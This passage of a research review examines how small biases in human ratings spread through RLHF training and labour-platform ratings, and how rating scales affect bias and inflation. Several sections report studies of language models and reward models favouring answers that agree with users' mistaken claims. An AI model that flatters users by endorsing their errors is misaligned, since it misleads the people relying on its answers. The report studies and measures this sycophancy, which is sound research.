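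$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings, picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings within a theme vary about as much as their ratings in general. The researchers take this as a sign that the person has weak preferences or none.

The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who rated requests as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is also hard to match to the detailed results, which come from simulated panels of five annotators. For 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (about 11%), the verdict changed when the panels contained only consistent annotators, and for 11 requests it changed when they contained only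 inconsistent ones. The 18.6% appears to add these two counts together. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, so even the 11% may not be entirely due to inconsistency.

### Could the filter exclude a legitimate group?

The annotators the filter drops are more permissive, so it clearly removes one point of view more than another. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards. But the measure may penalise people for judging each case on its merits. Suppose one annotator considers all questions about privacy dangerous and rates five of them 90, 95, 85, 90 and 90. Another considers whether each request has an innocent purpose and rates them 20, 80, 40, 90 and 10. The variances are 10 and 1,016. If the variance across all of each person's ratings is about 1,000, the first annotator gets a ratio of 0.01 and the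 second a ratio of 1, which looks like having no preference at all, even though the second may have thought harder about the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic traits only weakly predicted inconsistency among 97 annotators, with effects mostly indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that inconsistency is not specific to any demographic group, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. Women's ratios were an estimated 0.044 higher than men's, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. After accounting for traits like these, annotators' ratios typically differed by only about 0.09. If the estimate for women is right, a filter that drops the less consistent half would remove roughly 60% of women and 40% of men. The true difference could easily be zero, but a developer should still check who is left after filtering.

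Whether to filter out inconsistent annotators depends on their role. If they are there to apply the developer's own policy, the developer can drop those who apply it inconsistently. If they are there to provide evidence, it can give inconsistent annotators less weight, because their answers are less informative. But if they have authority as members of the public, inconsistency is a poor reason to remove them, just as voters don't lose the vote for changing their minds.

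Dropping questions is often safer than dropping raters. Of the 25 non-attitudes in PRISM, 18 concerned small talk, which a developer can leave out of the training data without excluding any rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice to find other questions that produce unstable answers. Repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They have not yet tested whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

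## What does optimisation do to a small bias?

Suppose raters choose the answer with some trait in 52% of comparisons. Training on this slight preference can make the trait much more common, because the policy moves towards whatever scores higher instead of matching the proportions in the raters' choices. How far it moves depends on the optimisation pressure. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this makes a trait more common. They studied agreement with users' mistakes, but the mathematics applies to any trait an answer can have or lack, such as a dialect or a character's gender.

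### How training turns a score into a probability

The RLHF objective, average reward minus a penalty for drift from the starting model, has an exact solution. The policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer $y$ and multiplies it by a weight that grows with the answer's reward $r(y)$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y) \times e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, which is the reciprocal of the penalty weight also called $\beta$ in the earlier training objective. A larger $\beta$ now lets the policy move further.

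Let $g$ be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for answers without it. Training then changes the share of answers with the trait by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(g,\ e^{\beta r})}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

with both parts calculated over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the weight. In other words, answers with the trait must have a larger average weight than answers without it. The same result is easier to use in terms of odds:

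$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{average weight with the trait}}{\text{average weight without it}}$$

Suppose users ask for a short story about a surgeon. The surgeon is a man in half of the starting model's stories and a woman in the other half, and the stories are otherwise equally good. Raters prefer the story with the man in 52% of pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of $\log(52/48)$, or 0.08. If $\beta$ is 10, the ratio of the weights is $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2, and 69% of the stories have a male surgeon after training. If raters preferred the man in 55% of pairs, the advantage would be 0.20 and the share would be 88%. The share would match the raters' original 52% preference only if $\beta$ were 1.

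The result also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its stories had a male surgeon, the same training would raise that to just 2.2%. A chatbot that almost never replies in African American English would therefore change little if raters disliked the dialect. Rater bias can change the model more where its answers already vary, such as in who appears in a story or how warmly it addresses a user who mentions being a woman.

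When groups of raters disagree, this process favours the larger group. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. With a 60% majority and a $\beta$ of 20, for example, odds of 1.5 to 1 among raters become about 3,300 to 1 in the policy. The paper traces this to the penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model and also keeps its answers varied. A developer who weakens the penalty to move the policy further from the starting model therefore also reduces variety.

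The starting model can also outweigh the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the policy discards a minority's preference because the starting model already favoured the other answer so heavily. If the starting model gives one of two answers 99% of the time and raters prefer the other by 60 to 40, training with a $\beta$ of 1 still leaves the first answer at 98.5%.

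### Which comparisons create the gap?

The score advantage for male surgeons can come only from mixed pairs, meaning comparisons between an answer with the trait and an answer without it. A comparison of two stories about men can teach the reward model about plot or style, but not about whether raters prefer men. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias by taking the probability $P$ that raters prefer the answer with the trait in each mixed pair and averaging the log-odds:

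$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, $B$ equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answers. A positive $B$ then means weak optimisation will make the trait more common.

This can differ from counting wins. Suppose 90% of the answers with the trait beat answers without it 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Answers with the trait then win 54% of mixed pairs, yet $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09. A few strong preferences outweigh many mild ones, so a developer who only counted wins would get the direction of the reward gap wrong.

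But a negative $B$ is reassuring only if optimisation is weak. In this example, training with a $\beta$ of 10 would raise the trait from 50% of answers to 98%, because the policy would almost stop producing the bad answers, and the remaining answers with the trait would be the ones raters like. Shapira and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which a trait spreads at first and then declines because a few answers without it have extremely high rewards.

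The theory also assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues prove a limit on the effect of imperfect fit in Bradley-Terry models. Suppose all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by one percentage point on average. To guarantee a positive reward gap, $B$ must then exceed $0.01/(0.1 \times 0.9)$, or 0.11. A uniform 55% preference meets this condition. A 52% preference is too small, so it could still reach the policy, but errors in the reward model could also cancel or reverse it.

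### What if some answers are better than others?

Real stories also differ in quality. If their quality scores have a standard deviation of one point and are unrelated to the surgeon's gender, 69% of the stories still have a male surgeon at a $\beta$ of 10. The differences in quality raise the average weight of both kinds of story by the same factor, so they don't change the share.

Quality differences do matter if the developer limits how far the policy can move. At a $\beta$ of 10, optimising for quality would move the policy about 50 nats from the starting model (a nat is a unit of KL divergence), compared with less than 0.1 when the stories differ only in the surgeon's gender. If the developer stopped at 2 nats, $\beta$ would be about 2 and the share of male surgeons 54%, because most of the allowed movement would have gone towards better stories.

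Developers can also optimise without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If four stories are otherwise tied, a bias of any size towards male surgeons will break the tie. When each story is equally likely to have a male or female surgeon, at least one of the four will have a male surgeon $1 - (1/2)^4$, or 94%, of the time, and the reward model will pick a story with a male surgeon in all of those cases.

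Quality differences weaken this effect much more. If quality has the same one-point standard deviation, an advantage of 0.08 changes which story wins only when the top scores are close. The best of four stories would have a male surgeon about 52% of the time, and the best of a hundred about 55%.

If a trait makes answers worse, raters' preference for quality works against their bias towards it. For example, agreeing with a user's mistake makes an answer less accurate. If raters add 0.08 for the agreement but subtract 0.30 for the error, the net effect is −0.22. Training with a $\beta$ of 10 would then reduce the share of such answers from 50% to 10%. So optimisation can amplify a modest preference for accuracy as well as a modest bias. But when stories with male and female surgeons are equally good, the preference for quality doesn't offset a bias towards male surgeons. A demographic bias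 may therefore be more persistent than a preference for agreement of the same size.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", and in others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts.

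Answers that supported the user had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the exceptions may also reflect style. They had told the language model to support the user without admitting any doubt, so the reward models could have been responding to an encouraging or confident tone. Not every prompt contained a real mistake; one asked the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggested blue. All three reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the rate in commercial systems could be quite different.

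The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N increased, answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and less sycophantic where it had scored correction higher. This is useful evidence that a gap measured on artificial answers applies to ordinary ones. However, the test was fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers.

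The second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This fits the general idea but doesn't obviously follow from the theory, since most prompts had favoured correction. The increase could come from large changes on a minority of prompts, or from a different reward in that model's training.

These experiments measured sycophancy, so applying their results to demographic traits is an inference. I think the inference is reasonable because the formula is the same for any trait, but it needs evidence that the reward model scores answers to the same question differently depending on the trait. Mire and colleagues found such a difference for dialect, though their automatic conversion of text to African American English may have exaggerated it.

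### How strong is the preference in human labels?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. An AI grader flagged answers that validated a user's claim when they should have challenged it. From their counts, we can calculate how often raters chose the flagged answer when only one answer in a pair was flagged. The last column applies the earlier formula to that preference, assuming that half of the starting model's answers are flagged and $\beta$ is 10.

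| Dataset | Only the chosen answer flagged | Only the rejected answer flagged | Flagged answer's share of wins | Share after idealised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% of pairs | 8.8% | 55% | 89% |
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% | 96% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% | 54% |

The raters' preferences are close to the 52% and 55% in the surgeon example, so biases of that size are realistic. The last column is only an illustration, because it treats every pair as having the same preference and the flagged answers may also have been better or worse in other ways. The flags are also unreliable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three AI graders, any two agreed on 71% to 78% of answers. Random errors in the flags would push the calculated preference towards 50%, so the true preference could be stronger.

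Raters often had good reason to prefer agreement. When users made valid factual claims in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn from such cases to favour agreement in general. It could then reward agreement with a false claim even if every rater had chosen correctly.

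They also measured how a bias grows during training, although the reward came from AI judges instead of people. They trained a small Llama model many times, with judges whose written criteria emphasised either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to value supportiveness and similar qualities agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the models trained to value the opposite. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

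The bias grew with optimisation, but much less than in the surgeon example, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy. One possible reason is that 1,000 steps left the model far from the theoretical optimum.

Finished models also vary widely in sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same set of mostly false or doubtful claims, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. A preference for agreement in human labels evidently doesn't have to produce a sycophantic chatbot.

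### Are people worse judges of answers to their own questions?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they are more likely than other people to hold a misconception that appears in the question. They call this arrangement author-coupled labelling.

Suppose an answer that endorses a misconception wins 70% of comparisons when the rater holds the misconception and 40% when the rater doesn't. If the raters are the people who asked the question, and they all hold the misconception, the answer wins 70% of the time. If the raters are strangers, a fifth of whom hold it, the answer wins $0.2 \times 70\% + 0.8 \times 40\%$, or 46%. Training would amplify the misconception in the first case and reduce it in the second.

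If the conjecture is right, feedback from chatbot users is riskier than feedback from outside annotators, because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the company changed several things at once.

The three datasets don't settle it either. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. Both groups showed some preference for inappropriate agreement. Community Alignment's annotators showed almost none, yet they also wrote many of their own prompts. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, they chose among four answers to either a set prompt or one of their own, then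 wrote every later prompt in the conversation.

This counts slightly against the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion. Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries and went through a training phase, and most of the answers they saw came from a model instructed to represent diverse values. In a better test, the author of each question and a stranger would rate the same pair of answers.

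Even if the conjecture holds, developers shouldn't simply replace users with outsiders. Someone who asked for a gentler version of an email is the best judge of whether it is gentle enough. Outsiders are better judges when the question contains a factual claim that the user may have got wrong.

### Feedback loops on labour platforms

A biased rating can also change the behaviour of the worker who receives it. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, modelled this with 40 workers, half of them from a marginalised group. Workers choose between high and low effort. Each job pays 1.20, and high effort costs the worker 1.00. Customers rate each job good or bad, but they sometimes rate a marginalised worker's good work as bad. The platform reserves places in its search results for workers with good ratings. Over time, workers copy the strategy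 that earns more within their own group.

High effort leaves a worker with 0.20 per job instead of 1.20, so it pays only if a good rating brings in more than six times as many jobs as a bad one. If customers wrongly give bad ratings to 30% of a marginalised worker's good jobs, a good rating has to bring in about eight times as many. When it brings in seven times as many, high effort pays for workers who are rated accurately but not for marginalised workers.

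In Smit and Santos's simulations, when five of ten search results were reserved for workers with good ratings, only the dominant group mostly chose high effort. The bias in ratings had therefore made the marginalised group's work worse. A researcher who later controlled for quality would miss this part of the harm.

With all ten places reserved, both groups mostly chose high effort. So relying more heavily on biased ratings can sometimes help the group they are biased against, by making good work worthwhile. But once both groups are working hard, reserving more places for good ratings improves service for customers while sending marginalised workers fewer jobs. In further simulations, also reserving some places for marginalised workers could restore much of the balance, with almost no effect on customers.

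The biases in these simulations are much larger than those in real ratings. To match the five-star gap on the home-services platform, customers in the model would have to wrongly give bad ratings to 3.5% of good jobs. High effort would then be worthwhile for workers facing this bias once a good rating brought in about 6.2 times as many jobs, barely above the dominant group's threshold of six. Few workers would change their behaviour over that difference. The home-services platform's pay formula is better evidence of how a small bias can harm workers, because it directly magnified a small rating gap.

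Repeated rounds of RLHF can create a different feedback loop, one that doesn't depend on the policy choosing to make less effort. Suppose the developer of the surgeon stories collects new labels after each round and measures the policy's drift from the latest model instead of the original one. If raters keep their 52% preference and $\beta$ stays at 10, each round multiplies the odds of a male surgeon by 2.2. The share rises from 50% to 69%, then to 83%, and reaches 98% after five rounds, the number Llama 2 went through. If the developer always measured drift from the original model, the share would stay at 69%. With the bias compounding, only about 4% of random pairs would contain one story of each kind by the fifth round, so the developer would have few chances to notice the bias in the labels.

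## Does changing the rating scale reduce bias or inflation?

Pay formulas and RLHF can both magnify a slight bias in ratings, so it would help to keep the bias out of the data. One way to try is to change the rating scale. The home-services platform did this when it replaced its five stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, a change researchers call dichotomisation.

In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) treated the unannounced switch to a two-point scale as a natural experiment, since customers couldn't adjust their behaviour in advance. Before the switch, the racial gap in top ratings was 3.5 percentage points. Afterwards, 95.9% of White workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-White workers' ratings were positive, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education article *How Different Rating Systems Affect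 the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*.

The earnings gap also closed, at least among workers who joined after the switch. Rotman School of Management reports no racial difference in their earnings for the same job. However, the company must also have changed its pay formula, since a pay bracket that starts at, say, 4.75 stars can't be applied to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If the new formula was less sensitive to small differences in ratings, some of the pay gap would have closed even if customers were as biased as before.

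The platform also changed its question, asking customers only whether they would use the contractor again. Someone who takes off a star because a plumber seemed unfriendly might still hire that plumber, so the new question may explain some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the two-option scale. Two options may also not be enough by themselves. TaskRabbit already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when Hannák and colleagues found lower ratings for Black workers there, although that study had weaker controls for quality.

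### How much of the gap closed?

When nearly everyone gets a positive rating, there is little room for any gap, so the fall from 3.5 percentage points to 0.5 doesn't show that the problem is solved. Log-odds are a better unit for comparing the two scales because differences in log-odds aren't compressed in this way near 100%. They are also the relevant unit for AI, since a reward model learns differences in log-odds.

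| Scale | White workers' top ratings | Non-White workers' top ratings | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Thumbs | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The last column was calculated for this report from the published percentages and is not a result of the study. By that measure, the gap between White and non-White workers fell by 57%, compared with 86% when measured in percentage points. Non-White workers were 27% more likely than White workers to miss the top rating before the switch and 12% more likely afterwards.

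Greater willingness to give the top rating could explain about three quarters of the fall in the gap between White and non-White workers, from 3.5 points to 0.5. If the bias had stayed at 0.28 and only this willingness had changed, non-White workers would have been at about 94.7% when White workers were at 95.9%, a gap of 1.2 points. Only the remaining quarter of the fall would then come from bias having less influence on customers' judgements.

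The log-odds estimates are also uncertain, by an amount that depends on how many ratings each group received in each period. If the 69,971 ratings were split evenly between the two groups and the two periods, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.22 to 0.34 for stars, 0.02 to 0.22 for thumbs, and 0.04 to 0.28 for the reduction. If only 20,000 ratings came after the switch, and a quarter of all ratings were for non-White workers, the intervals would be −0.03 to 0.28 for thumbs and roughly zero to 0.32 for the reduction. The true intervals are probably wider, because both calculations treat every rating as independent, while many ratings were of the same workers.

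So the bias probably fell, but it may not have disappeared, and what remained could matter in AI training. If half of the starting model's answers have a trait and raters penalise it by 0.28, the idealised training described earlier, with an optimisation strength $\beta$ of 10, would leave the trait in only 6% of answers. With a penalty of 0.12, the share would be 23%, which is still less than half of the original 50%.

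### Does a good-or-bad question change how people judge?

Botelho and colleagues think a two-option scale makes customers ask whether the work was good or bad, which leaves less room for their personal beliefs. A customer choosing between thumbs up and thumbs down can't take one star off good work, and would have to call it bad to lower the rating.

They tested this in their online experiments. In the first, with 652 participants, the switch to thumbs helped non-White workers most when the rater held modern racist beliefs. This fits the theory, since people without such beliefs have less bias to remove. But the lower bar for a thumbs up is a problem here too, because if most participants give one, the racial gap will shrink in percentage points even if racist beliefs influence them as much as ever.

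Two further experiments, with 1,435 and 528 participants, examined the mechanism. The most useful comparison kept the five stars and changed only the instructions. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that when the researchers told participants to focus solely on whether the performance was good or bad, those with stronger racist beliefs rated non-White workers more favourably than similar participants without that instruction. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the study's most interesting discovery.

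This is the best evidence that how people think about the rating matters, not just the number of buttons. It isn't conclusive, because telling people to think in terms of good and bad could also make them more generous to everyone. If a participant takes "good" to mean "five stars", the instruction lowers the standard for a top rating, just as thumbs do. Participants also said their opinions and biases were less likely to affect their ratings when they had two options, but people are poor judges of their own biases, so this adds little evidence.

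The researchers call for replication and note that they studied only male workers. A similar study of gender suggests that the finding wasn't due to chance. In *Scaling Down Inequality* (2019), Rivera and Tilcsik examined a North American university that changed its teaching evaluations from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, the gap between male and female instructors was significantly smaller on the six-point scale. Rivera and Tilcsik then gave participants an identical lecture transcript, varying only the instructor's gender and the length of the scale, and found the same pattern.

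Raters can still mark someone down slightly on a six-point scale, so a lack of options doesn't easily explain that result. Rivera and Tilcsik suggest that a perfect ten brings to mind exceptional brilliance, which people associate more with men, while a six out of six has no such meaning. If they are right, a platform should consider what raters associate with its highest rating as well as how many ratings it offers.

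### What a thumbs up leaves out

Rice Business reports the researchers' view that replacing five stars with thumbs up or down loses little information, because about 85% of customers were already giving five stars.

The share of jobs given the top rating rose from 85% with five stars to 96% with thumbs up or down. By Filippas and colleagues' entropy measure, this reduced the most information a rating can convey from 0.61 bits to about 0.26. Dichotomisation therefore did nothing to fix inflation on this platform.

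Suppose one worker gets five stars on 85% of jobs and a better one on 90%. A platform would need about 680 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If switching to thumbs up or down gives the first worker a thumbs up on 95.7% of jobs and keeps the same gap in log-odds, the better worker gets one on 97.2%, and the platform would need about 2,200 ratings of each. Both numbers are higher than the 500 most recent ratings that Uber averages for each driver.

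A platform that only wants to find out who does unacceptable work may reasonably accept this loss of detail, because it doesn't need to rank everyone else. It could also collect the detail separately. The researchers suggest thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on several well-defined criteria, such as punctuality and tidiness, or a way for customers to give detailed feedback that doesn't affect pay. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some support for using several criteria. In that research, a single overall rating better separated good from bad, but ratings on several criteria came closer to experts' judgements.

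### Words in place of stars

A platform can also reduce inflation by making the top rating harder to give. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, tested this in the same labour market where Filippas and colleagues had studied inflation. For 90 days in summer 2018, the platform added an optional question to the form clients fill in after a job, and randomly assigned clients to different versions of it. About 67,000 clients submitted feedback.

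Some clients answered the question "How would you rate this freelancer overall?" with a number from 0 to 5. Others chose from *terrible*, *mediocre*, *good*, *great*, *phenomenal* and *best possible freelancer!* Other versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with others they had hired. The verbal scales all had more positive options than negative ones, so a client could praise someone without using the top rating.

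On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were the maximum, compared with no more than 35.8% on the verbal scales. Because the platform assigned clients at random, and the numeric and adjective versions asked the same question, the difference must come from the answer options. Ratings on the verbal scales were much more spread out, but clients were still generous. When they compared their freelancer with others they had hired, more than 80% rated them above average or better.

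One version told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. This promise made no significant difference, although it should have made clients harsher if guilt drives inflation, as Filippas and colleagues argue. Clients may not have believed it, or may have assumed that answers to the other versions would not affect the score either, since the new question appeared among the private ones.

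Garg and Johari suggest instead that people dislike feeling dishonest. Five stars has come to mean "acceptable", so a client can give five stars for mediocre work without feeling that they have lied, but calling the same person the best freelancer they have ever hired would be plainly false. In Filippas and colleagues' model, the verbal scale increases $b$, the benefit of rating honestly. This doesn't refute the guilt theory, but it means a platform can change the wording of its scale even when it can't change how customers feel about workers.

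The verbal ratings didn't noticeably inflate during the 90 days, whereas the platform's original star ratings rose from an average of about 3.8 to 4.1 in the three months after their launch in 2007. But 90 days is short, and most clients rated only a few jobs. Among clients who gave at least ten ratings, Garg and Johari found slow inflation that could reach a full point after 100 ratings. Verbal scales may therefore resist inflation well where customers come and go, but less well where the same people rate every day, as paid annotators do.

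Some clients also didn't read the options. When the platform randomized the order of the options, clients picked the first one 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. Carelessness alone would therefore slightly inflate ratings on a verbal scale that always lists the best rating first.

### Different questions for different raters

A verbal scale with six options can also be broken into yes-or-no questions, such as "Was this freelancer good or better?" and "Was this freelancer the best you have hired?" Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, point out that most people use only the extremes of a longer scale anyway. A platform can still choose how strict a yes-or-no question is, and they calculated how strict it should be for the platform to learn about workers as fast as possible.

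Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, show that asking different raters different questions is better still. Suppose workers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and four customers rate each worker. If all four answer the same easy question, almost every worker gets four yeses. Instead, the platform asks the first customer whether the worker's quality is above 0.2, and asks the other three about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. A worker at 0.7 then gets three yeses and a worker at 0.5 gets two, so the platform ranks them correctly.

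With $k$ ratings, this design sorts workers into $k+1$ equal bands. Two workers in different bands always end up in the right order, and two in the same band tie. If accuracy means the chance of ranking a random pair correctly minus the chance of ranking it wrongly, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1}$$

because $1/(k+1)$ is the chance that both workers fall in the same band. With ten ratings, accuracy is 0.91. The best single question that Shan and colleagues found reaches about 0.79, and they prove that none can exceed 0.853.

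A platform can do better by choosing each question after seeing the previous answers. It first asks whether the worker is in the top half, then whether they are in the top half of whichever half that answer indicates, and so on. Accuracy rises to $1 - 1/2^k$ with $k$ ratings, or 0.999 with ten. But the platform then has to rank workers by the whole sequence of answers instead of counting yeses, and it can't collect the ratings simultaneously.

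These figures assume that every rater can tell exactly which side of a line a worker falls on, which real people can't. The model also leaves out differences between raters, so the chance of a yes depends only on the worker and the question. Shan and colleagues point out that the model still applies if the platform matches raters to workers at random, because it can use the average rater's answers. But those averages would be less clear-cut, so accuracy would be lower than the formula gives.

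One of their results still holds when answers are noisy. Any single question can be improved by asking half of the raters an easier one and the other half a harder one. For example, if a worker has a 40% chance of a yes from each of two raters, the split gives an 80% chance from one and no chance from the other. The expected number of yeses stays at 0.8, but its variance falls from 0.48 to 0.16.

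The model also has no term for bias against the workers being rated. Suppose customers see a marginalised worker's quality as 0.02 lower than it is. With the four questions above, the 8% of these workers whose true quality is just above one of the lines each lose one yes. With a single question at 0.2, only 2% lose anything, but they each lose all four yeses. The average loss is the same in both cases, so using several questions spreads the harm from bias across more workers without reducing it.

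### The conflict between the two remedies

Switching to a two-option scale lowered the standard for a top rating, while verbal scales raise it. Because these effects are opposed, a platform that wants less bias and less inflation can't simply adopt both.

The table shows why. It assumes that a better worker has an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds and that bias lowers a worker's log-odds by 0.28, whatever the question.

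| Question | Ordinary worker | Better worker | Ordinary worker who faces bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as "Would you use them again?" | 96% say yes | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| Five stars or fewer | 87% give five stars | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Strict, such as "Were they the best you have hired?" | 35% say yes | 47.0% | 28.9% |

An easy question nearly hides the bias, but it also hides the better worker's skill, while a strict question reveals both. On these assumptions, the choice of question changes only how much of the raters' opinion reaches the platform, not how fair the raters are.

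However, bias may be stronger at some points on the scale than at others. If customers mostly express it by taking one star off good work, an easy question should remove some of it while still catching bad work. The fall from 0.28 to 0.12 in log-odds supports this, but the estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive. Rivera and Tilcsik's work suggests that bias may also grow at the top, where a rating implies brilliance. If so, "best possible freelancer!" could be a particularly bad label for women in male-dominated fields. Garg and Johari designed their trial to measure information, not discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the label has this effect.

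For now, the best choice depends on what the ratings are for. An easy question suits a platform that uses ratings to decide who should lose access to the app, because it needs to recognise unacceptable work. A platform that uses ratings to rank good workers needs a stricter question, and should check whether the results differ by race and gender.

### Five-point and binary labels in AI training

Developers face the same choice when they ask people to rate single answers. In their second experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings in three formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' toxicity scores were lower than the untrained model's by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings, and 0.198 with binary ratings. The five-point ratings therefore reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary ones.

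The experiment didn't test dichotomisation, so this result isn't evidence against it. Every participant used a five-point scale. The researchers made the binary labels afterwards by merging "agree" with "strongly agree", doing the same for disagreement, and dropping the neutral answers. If a two-option scale works by changing how people think while they rate, merging their answers later can't have that effect, because any bias that led someone to pick "agree" instead of "neutral" would already be in the data.

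The outcome was also toxicity, not bias. The result shows that throwing away detail makes labels less useful for training, but not whether dichotomising them reduces bias. The size of that loss is unclear, because dropping the neutral answers left less data. Direct preference optimisation, the training method, also needs pairs in which one answer did better than the other. If people used every option equally often, two random ratings would tie 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 50% of the time on a binary one, so the five-point data may have provided more usable pairs.

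### Ratings or comparisons?

Comparisons don't require raters to decide how good something must be to earn a given score. To measure the benefit, researchers need the same people to judge the same things both ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, rated qualities such as composition and brush technique from 1 to 5. They also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed.

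The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Each expert made about 24 comparisons per painting for every rating, which would give comparisons an advantage, but Zhao and colleagues report that the difference remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

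Ratings had one advantage over comparisons, which can rank the paintings but can't show whether the best one is excellent or merely the best of a poor set. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, treated those ratings as fixed points, and used comparisons to place the other paintings around them. A developer could use a similar method to check whether a chatbot's answers are improving over time, though judging paintings is quite different from judging advice.

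Greater agreement doesn't mean less bias, since a prejudice shared by all five experts would make them agree more. Comparisons may even expose bias the most. On an easy question, raters judge whether an answer meets a low standard, and most good answers do. In a comparison, the standard is the other answer, so when the two are about equally good, factors other than quality can decide between them. A bias of 0.28 in log-odds, which would produce a gap of about one percentage point on an easy question, would lead raters comparing two equally good answers to choose the disfavoured one only 43% of the time instead of 50%.

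Developers can't simply switch to easy questions, because most answers from a good chatbot are acceptable and a reward model would learn little from ratings that are nearly all thumbs up. Dropping weak preferences would be closer to removing the four-star option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", and later repeat some of the comparisons. People chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, but only 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the "much better" choices to test their models.

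If a subtle bias mostly turns ties into slight preferences, dropping those preferences would remove some of the bias, but this is a guess. Dropping them would also remove honest judgements about small differences in quality. The evidence that slight preferences are unreliable is also thin, because with just 75 repeated comparisons, the difference between 73.9% and 58.6% could easily be chance.

### What a real test would involve

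A proper test would randomly assign annotators to one of four formats before they see any answers: thumbs up or down, five stars, verbal options, or comparing pairs. The researchers would also randomly vary a demographic cue in the answers, such as a name or a dialect, while keeping the content the same. To separate the effect of the scale from that of the instructions, they should also tell some of the five-star annotators to focus on whether the answer is good or bad.

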